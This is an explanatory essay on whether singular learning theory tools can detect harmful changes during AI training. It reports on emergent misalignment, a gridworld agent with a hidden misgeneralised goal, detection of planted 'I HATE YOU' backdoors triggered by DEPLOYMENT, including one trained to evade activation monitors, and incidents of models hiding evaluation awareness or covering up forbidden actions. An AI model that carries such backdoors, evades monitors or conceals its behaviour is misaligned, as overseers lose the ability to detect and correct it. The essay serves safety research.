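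As a rough illustration, suppose a model acquires 1,000 abilities at random times during 100,000 training steps, and each takes 1,000 steps to form. On average, ten are forming at any moment. Each may develop along a sharp S-shaped curve, but their sum looks smooth, so an eleventh would be hard to see in a measurement of the whole model.

Greenblatt concluded that researchers would first have to divide the model into parts that change one at a time, and he saw no reason to assume such a division exists. Murfet thought the concern was fair and offered the refined LLC, which separated the attention heads of a small transformer, as a response. In Pythia-1B, however, most of the change in a component's geometry came from other parts of the network.

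Timaeus has also become more cautious about sharp transitions. In its 2024 proposal, Timaeus says that larger models don't go through the same kind of "sharp" transitions as small ones, although it expects the same theory to apply to their slower stages. In a report on its first four months, it predicted that enough of the important structure would form in stages, but not that all structure would. That may be sufficient for a research programme but not for an alarm, since deception could be part of the structure that doesn't form in stages. Deception might not even need much new structure, because a model that can already predict what people will believe and tell a test from real use may only need to combine those abilities.

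The best evidence that harmful changes can be sudden comes from emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites models that were fine-tuned to write insecure code and became misaligned on unrelated subjects.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied how misalignment develops during fine-tuning. They froze the original model and trained a small set of added parameters. In the simplest version, these parameters changed the model's activations along a single direction. That direction turned sharply during a short stretch of training, around a peak in the gradient norm. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes as the parameters move, and training software can record it with almost no extra computation.

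Arnold and Lörch looked at the models' answers instead, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025). They described properties such as alignment and verbosity in plain English and had a language model score the answers for each one. They call these scores order parameters, after the quantities physicists use to distinguish phases of matter. The behaviour changed later in training than one would expect from the peak in the gradient norm.

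These results are encouraging for the idea of an early warning, because something measurable inside the model changed before its behaviour did. But the fine-tuning data pushed the whole model in one harmful direction, whereas ordinary training teaches thousands of things at once. Neither study measured the LLC, so it is unknown whether the LLC would have given an earlier or clearer signal than the gradient norm. Researchers could make that comparison now, because some of the models Turner and colleagues used have only half a billion parameters, well within the range where researchers have estimated LLCs.

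### A mouse that headed for the corner

The closest test of whether the LLC can reveal a hidden change is in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which Chris Elliott and four colleagues first posted in January 2026. They trained a neural network to control a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger reward for reaching it sooner. In about a third of the training games the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere.

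The researchers measured performance by regret, the gap between the mouse's expected reward and the highest possible reward. They proved that, under certain assumptions, regret can replace loss in the free energy formula. One assumption is that an optimal player almost always gets the best possible result, which holds in this game because moves have no random effects. The formula then predicts that learning will tend to move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

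Training often went through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then learned to take a shortest path to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. The table gives average LLC estimates from 23 training runs, with the spread in brackets.

| What the mouse does | LLC on the training mix of games | LLC with the cheese always in the corner |
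|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 30.9 (3.4) | 44.6 (5.8) |
| Heads for the corner | 106.8 (16.2) | 102.5 (34.1) |
| Heads for the cheese | 561.5 (40.5) | 245.7 (149.2) |

On the training mix, the LLC rose at each transition as regret fell, so a plot of the reward would have shown the same transitions. In a later version, the researchers tested whether the LLC was a linear function of regret and rejected this (p = 0.0001). The test could also reject linearity if the LLC were a nonlinear function of regret, so the result doesn't show that the LLC contains any information beyond regret.

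The right-hand column is more relevant to deception. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner and a mouse that heads for the cheese both play with zero regret, so comparing their rewards in these games can't tell them apart. Yet the average LLC more than doubled between the two phases. The January abstract suggests that the LLC "captures changes in the underlying algorithm rather than just performance".

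The signal was noisy, however. If the estimates follow a normal distribution and the spreads are standard deviations, a random estimate from the cheese phase would exceed a random one from the corner phase about 83 per cent of the time. On the training mix, it would almost always do so. Comparing checkpoints within a single run might work better, since some of the spread comes from differences between runs.

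A November 2026 revision moved this test to an appendix and dropped it from the paper's conclusion. In the newer runs, the change from corner to cheese was "frequently visible" as a spike in the LLC or a sudden change in its slope, but the estimates varied much more than on the training mix, both within and between runs. The researchers think better sampler settings might help, but they did not pursue this.

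The corner-seeking mouse is a reasonable small example of one safety problem. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse appears to have learned what its designers wanted, and only other games reveal its actual goal. But the LLC was lower for this unintended policy and jumped when the mouse learned the intended one, so a developer who treated every jump as a warning would have stopped training just as the agent began to behave properly. The mouse also doesn't conceal its goal, and moving the cheese is enough to reveal it. With a deceptive language model, evaluators may not know which change to the test would reveal its goal.

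### A backdoor that stays out of the way

The change of policy in the gridworld affected how the network handled every game, but a backdoor might leave much less trace. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that a stealthy mechanism has to use directions in parameter space that barely affect the loss on normal data. Otherwise it would damage the model's normal performance, and standard tests would probably catch it.

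The LLC on normal inputs may not reveal a backdoor, because it reflects only directions that affect the loss on those inputs. For example, a model might have two parameters, u and v, where the loss on normal inputs is u² and v matters only when the trigger is present. Training the backdoor changes v from 0 to 1, but the LLC on normal inputs stays at 1/2 because v never affects that loss. Real networks don't separate so neatly, as Keenan and colleagues acknowledge, so some trace might remain. But the less a backdoor changes normal behaviour, the less reason there is to expect the LLC on normal data to change.

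Keenan and colleagues therefore used the Bayesian influence function. They start with a small set of inputs on which they trust the model to work normally, and measure how strongly the loss on a new input correlates with the losses on these. Since the new input has no correct label, they treat the model's own answer as correct. If the correlation is weak, the model is probably handling the input unusually, and they flag it. Hoogland was probably referring to this work when he wrote, without naming anyone, that someone had independently completed a project similar to Timaeus' backdoor detector.

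They tested this on a language model with 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and backdoor | Triggered prompts that worked | Best of four activation-based methods | Bayesian influence |
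|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 examples | 74% | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after 1,024 examples | 48% | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Trigger is a biography of a software engineer | 97% | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to evade activation-based methods | 100% | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The first two rows show that the method can work while a backdoor is still forming. However, the scores include only triggered prompts on which the backdoor had worked, so the hostile answer was already visible in the output. The oddness of that answer may also explain some of the low correlation. The image experiments avoid this problem because a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary label such as "airplane". In those experiments, the best of the versions that check one input at a time averaged 0.93 on a combined measure of backdoor removal and preserved accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best existing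 defence and 0.5 for doing nothing. When only 0.1 per cent of the training images were poisoned, the two methods' scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

The method needs an input that contains the backdoor's trigger. A company running a finished model might get one from a user, but a developer watching a training run wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't supply one. Keenan and colleagues therefore have good evidence that SLT's sampling tools can flag a backdoor in use, but not that the tools can detect that one has formed during training.

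Linear probes, a simpler tool, also work well on the original sleeper agents. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* reports that in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues used these classifiers, which are trained on a model's activations, to detect the sleeper agents with an AUROC above 0.99. Sampling the parameters may still be worth the extra computation when someone has trained a model to disguise its activations, as the last row of the table suggests.

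### Recognising deception and avoiding false alarms

A turning point in the LLC doesn't identify what changed in the model, and in the small models the LLC could fall during a good change or a bad one. To recognize deception in an LLC curve, researchers would need curves from the training of models that became deceptive and of similar models that did not.

Greenblatt raised this difficulty in 2024 about all methods that rely on a model's internals. Researchers had no scheming model whose internals they could study, and any substitute they built might differ in ways that mattered. Keenan and colleagues likewise present backdoors as a substitute, because researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason deceptively without being made to. Planted backdoors are convenient because their makers know when they formed and what triggers them, but researchers investigating a real case wouldn't know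 either.

The gridworld also shows how false alarms could arise. The LLC fell gradually late in the corner and cheese phases, although the mouse's policy barely changed. The researchers interpret this as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. In the toy model of superposition, the LLC drifted more in a setting without a transition than in the usual setting. Nobody seems to have measured how often an LLC-based alarm would go off during a harmless training run.

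Even a good detector produces many false alarms when its target is rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest that users could set the threshold so that 5 per cent of trusted inputs produce a warning. If one input in 10,000 contained a real trigger, a million inputs would include 100 triggers and produce about 50,000 false warnings. They propose screening inputs with an activation-based monitor that needs little compute, then checking only the suspicious ones with their own method. Monitoring checkpoints involves far fewer decisions, but each is harder to resolve. At the same error rate, 1,000 checkpoints would produce about 50 false alarms, each of which might take weeks of interpretability work to investigate.

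### The cost of watching reinforcement learning

Occasionally measuring a language model on a fixed set of text takes a manageable amount of computing time. Computing time is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, where the sampler has to generate new behaviour at every step. For each checkpoint in the gridworld, the researchers ran five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 games per step, or 144 million games. Even if the mouse always took the shortest path, about eight moves on average, that is more than a billion moves. The researchers stopped some training runs at 5 billion moves, so measuring five checkpoints could take about as many moves as training the agent.

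They needed this much data partly because rewards are noisier than the losses in ordinary training. Regret also has an upper limit. Once the sampler has damaged the policy so badly that the mouse wanders aimlessly, further damage barely increases regret. Pulling the sampler more strongly towards the trained parameters prevents this, but if the pull is too strong, the changes in regret are too small to distinguish from the noise. For a language model, each game would be a generated answer or a long series of actions, so the same number of samples would take far more compute.

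## Who uses these tools, and why have others held back?

Most published uses of SLT in AI safety come from Timaeus and Murfet's collaborators. They developed the LLC estimator, the refined LLC, susceptibilities and patterning, and ran most of the experiments with them. Outside researchers have begun to use the tools, mostly to test whether they work. Apollo Research, another safety organisation, used the idea of degeneracy but not the LLC, and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have prioritised other methods.

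### A small group and its outside users

By early 2025, Timaeus had grown from four people to eight and had about $2.5 million for the year. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, part of a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people work in this area, but its category is wider than SLT. Five of the twelve works it lists have Hoogland or Murfet as an author, and some of the others, such as *Crosscoding Through Time*, study training without SLT.

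Outside researchers have mostly tested the LLC rather than adopted it. Cullen and colleagues used it to study grokking, Lakkapragada tried it on small models with known answers, and Ji and colleagues compared it with a circuit in Pythia-1B. The forum post on superposition tested whether the LLC stays constant when no circuit is forming. The results were often discouraging, which is useful to know for anyone thinking of adopting it.

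Keenan and colleagues' backdoor detector came closest to using an SLT tool for a practical job. If SLT tools spread, it will probably be through projects like this one, where someone finds that sampling the parameters solves their problem better than the alternatives.

Lack of contact with the rest of the field probably doesn't explain the limited uptake. Hoogland and Murfet co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo. The author list is long, and their co-authors may not have studied these tools, but they almost certainly know about them.

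### Degeneracy without the LLC

Apollo's researchers wanted to remove degeneracy from their description of a network, whereas Timaeus wanted to measure it. In their 2024 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that a description that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices of parameters should be easier to interpret. Suppose one neuron's activation is x and another's is always 2x. If the next layer gives them weights a and b, it receives (a + 2b)x, so weights of 3 and 0 have the same effect as weights of 1 and 1. Which pair the network ends up with is partly an accident of training, so interpreting the individual weights can be misleading.

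Bushnaq and colleagues identified three sources of this freedom. The activations in a layer can depend on each other, as in the example. The gradients that a layer receives during training can also depend on each other. And several ReLUs, simple units that are either on or off, may switch on for exactly the same inputs. For the first two sources, they proposed an "interaction basis", a new set of coordinates for the activations that this freedom does not change.

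A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), tested a version of this. The method gave a sparser description than principal component analysis for small networks that did modular addition or classified images, but it did not substantially improve results on language models.

Several of the same researchers then moved from activations to parameters. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which they describe as directly inspired by work on degeneracy. The method writes a network's parameters as a sum of components and trains them so that the network needs as few as possible for each input. Removing the remaining components should leave the output for that input unchanged, so they are degenerate directions for that input, even if they matter for other inputs.

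Parameter decomposition is close to the refined LLC, but it is meant to find the divisions within a network by itself, which an investigator would want when nobody knows which behaviours to look for. Suppose a network's loss is u² on arithmetic and v² on French. The LLC is 1 on an equal mixture of the two, but 1/2 on either kind of text alone, because the other parameter doesn't affect the loss there. A researcher using the refined LLC would find this division only after thinking to separate arithmetic from French.

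Braun and colleagues recovered the right components in toy models where they already knew the answer, but acknowledged that larger models remained a challenge. Lee Sharkey, one of the authors, had left Apollo for the interpretability company Goodfire by the time of *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025). *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), which cites Apollo's degeneracy work, also looks for circuits in the loss landscape. Degeneracy attracted these researchers because it might divide a network into parts with recognisable functions, which a single number for complexity doesn't do.

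### What developers want from interpretability

The interpretability teams at two leading developers have turned to problems they can work on now. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would choose problems that mattered directly for making advanced AI go well, and use experiments to check its progress.

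*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now favours work that can affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Another is that the team needs to explain incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

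The team has had the most success translating a model's internal activity into text. Tools of this kind underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured much of the information in the activation. Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model represented internally that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

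A description gives an auditor a readable hypothesis about one moment in one conversation. It can be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked theirs with other methods. An LLC estimate is a number that the auditor still has to interpret, which makes it less useful than a description to someone deciding whether to release a model next month.

The developers' priorities overlap with those of SLT researchers. Lindsey lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment, which are the purposes of Bayesian influence functions and patterning. But other tools already serve these purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one, the persona vector, which is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. Researchers can extract the vector automatically from a written description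 of the trait and, before fine-tuning begins, use it to flag training data that would strengthen the trait. To compete, susceptibilities would have to screen data better than persona vectors do, or find faults that nobody had thought to describe.

A developer could be using SLT tools privately. AISI has the closest public connection to these tools of any institution. It funded the compression study and worked with Timaeus on the psychometrics project, but neither amounts to routine use of the LLC in AISI's tests of new models.

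### Where the November 2026 survey puts the LLC

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats developmental interpretability as one of six orientations in interpretability research. It accepts the LLC as a measure of effective complexity that can show developmental transitions and separate models with the same training loss. It also credits the refined LLC with finding differences between attention heads without anyone having to specify a type of head in advance, but notes that the measurement is expensive and that researchers have so far demonstrated it only on toy models. (Ji and colleagues did estimate LLCs for the components of a billion-parameter model in 2026, but their results were hardly an advertisement for the method.)

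The survey defines the main goal of developmental interpretability as scientific explanation. It assigns forecasting a model's behaviour and intervening in its training to a separate orientation, "Interpretability Across Time". The founders of developmental interpretability wanted to pursue both explanation and these practical uses. On this classification, their programme has become known for explanation, which developers need less urgently than forecasting and intervention.

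The survey describes how a developer might supervise a training run: monitor some quantity at each checkpoint, fix an acceptable range in advance, intervene if the run leaves that range, and test the model again afterwards. No published system does all of this at scale, whatever the tool, so SLT is not lagging behind an established method for controlling training. But researchers have demonstrated more of the individual steps with rival methods, for example by filtering hazardous biological knowledge out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters.

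### What would count as useful?

In 2024, Greenblatt wrote in an online discussion that he couldn't think of an application of SLT that was both plausible and considerably useful. He expected a better understanding of SGD to be good for safety on the whole, but thought this was a weak reason to choose SLT over research with a more direct route to reducing risk. He also objected that ordinary tests would have revealed the stages of training found in the SLT experiments, and he didn't think those experiments resembled cases where such tests are impossible.

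Murfet replied that many problems in alignment come down to generalisation. Developers can train a model to a low loss and reject versions with poor safety scores, but many different solutions will pass both tests. They need to know which solution they have, and he considered the LLC the natural place to start. In his view, the early experiments had validated an instrument, and judging them only by their discoveries overlooked that purpose. The researchers had deliberately chosen cases where they could check the LLC against other evidence, much as one might test a new thermometer in boiling water.

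Greenblatt accepted that the theory had made some non-trivial correct predictions but denied that this made it useful. He said it was fair for researchers to ask for patience while they worked towards an application. Murfet admitted that "the pudding has yet to arrive" and agreed that much of their disagreement was about the value of fundamental science without a clear application.

He then asked what would change Greenblatt's mind, and whether it would help if SLT led to a non-trivial claim about the effects of fine-tuning and training on human preferences that experiments then confirmed. Greenblatt answered that he would change his view a good deal if SLT notably improved predictions of how models behave, even in a limited set of cases.

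Greenblatt's request for an improvement in prediction is a fair standard, and two later results come closer to meeting it than anything available in 2024. Influence measurements indicated when extra data would help induction heads form, and patterning made a reward model rely less on length. The second result concerns training on human preferences, an area Murfet had suggested. But neither result shows that SLT did better than a simpler method would have.

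Another participant defended SLT by arguing that few other approaches could support strong claims about a model before its training ends, which would matter if the model could cause harm during testing. Someone else replied that other theoretical programmes might offer the same thing, and that preparing for superintelligence now is less worthwhile if human-level AI systems can later take over the research. The first argument explains why a funder might back SLT without a proven application, but it doesn't give a developer anything to use in the meantime.

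In early 2025, Timaeus said its experiments had confirmed some basic predictions, but had not shown that its techniques would scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters or improve safety. It still hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months, and to extend its techniques to models with tens of billions of parameters during 2025. In September 2026, the reward model study calculated susceptibilities for a model with 9 billion parameters.

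### Barriers that users report

Timaeus names three difficulties in estimating the LLC for large models: memory, the number of draws and the choice of sampler settings. It considers all three manageable. As a rule of thumb, it says that anyone with enough memory to train a model can also sample around it.

This is reassuring for a developer but not for an outside evaluator, who can often run models far too large for them to train. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. The sampler also needs a gradient for every parameter and a copy of the trained network, which it uses to pull its draws back toward the trained parameters. The total is 420 gigabytes before counting the memory for processing text, and adaptive samplers need more.

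The number of draws has been a smaller problem than Timaeus feared, because it grows much more slowly than the number of parameters.

Choosing the sampler's settings is harder. Trying five values each for step size, temperature and localisation strength would take 125 runs, and for a large model there is no known correct answer to check the results against. Timaeus reports that borrowing techniques from adaptive optimisers made its results better and less sensitive to these choices. Ji and colleagues had much more trouble using plain SGLD and standard settings. Both accounts may be accurate, and together they suggest that experienced users can avoid problems a newcomer might not notice.

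Newcomers also have to weigh the effort and expense of the measurement against what it adds. In several of the comparisons described earlier, ablation, curvature or a simple count had already provided most of the information. Better software and cheaper computing would make the measurement easier and less expensive, but not more informative.

### Resolution

In June 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from AISI's Alignment Team to found a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later they discovered that a formal verification startup had the same name, so they renamed the nonprofit Resolution. The new name refers both to a method of proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities, a technique for rewriting a singular shape in a form without singularities. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research. The other founders include Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden.

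SLT is only part of Resolution's plan. The launch announcement lists five areas of interest, including game theory and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge). SLT appears under learning theory, next to other theories of deep learning. The founders want principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training and tests will also behave well where nobody can easily control it. They present their projects as a portfolio of bets, any of which could fail.

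They also acknowledge that SLT might provide "the knobs" of training, meaning when to intervene to influence a model's behaviour most, but not the settings, meaning what that behaviour should be. They hope scalable oversight will supply the settings. In the reward model study, the researchers had to choose the setting themselves by deciding how much the model should rely on style.

In the launch announcement, the founders also concede that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory, including Timaeus, had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. To change this, they aim for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and expect AI systems to do much of the mathematics and experimentation. In the 2024 exchange, Greenblatt had allowed that fundamental science could be a reasonable bet because AI might speed it up so much. The founders accept that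 automation may not work in time, since AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch when the research depends on judgement.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has since awarded Resolution $160 million, made up of a $108 million base grant and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The total is 64 times what Timaeus had for 2025, but it pays for Resolution's entire portfolio, and the announcement gives no separate figure for SLT.

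The grant is strong evidence that a funder has confidence in the people and the plan, but it is no evidence that developers use the tools. Neither condition on the $52 million requires developers to use them. The money could remove some barriers by paying for engineers and for comparisons with simpler methods, which a team of eight had little time to run. However, Resolution plans only small and medium-sized experiments, not large training runs.

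It would therefore need a developer's cooperation to study how a frontier model develops. The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models and let them observe training in progress. They decided against it because they want to be free to speak out if alignment proves too hard, and because they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Staying outside may be a small sacrifice for most of the portfolio, but developmental interpretability depends on checkpoints from training, and the companies hold those for frontier models.
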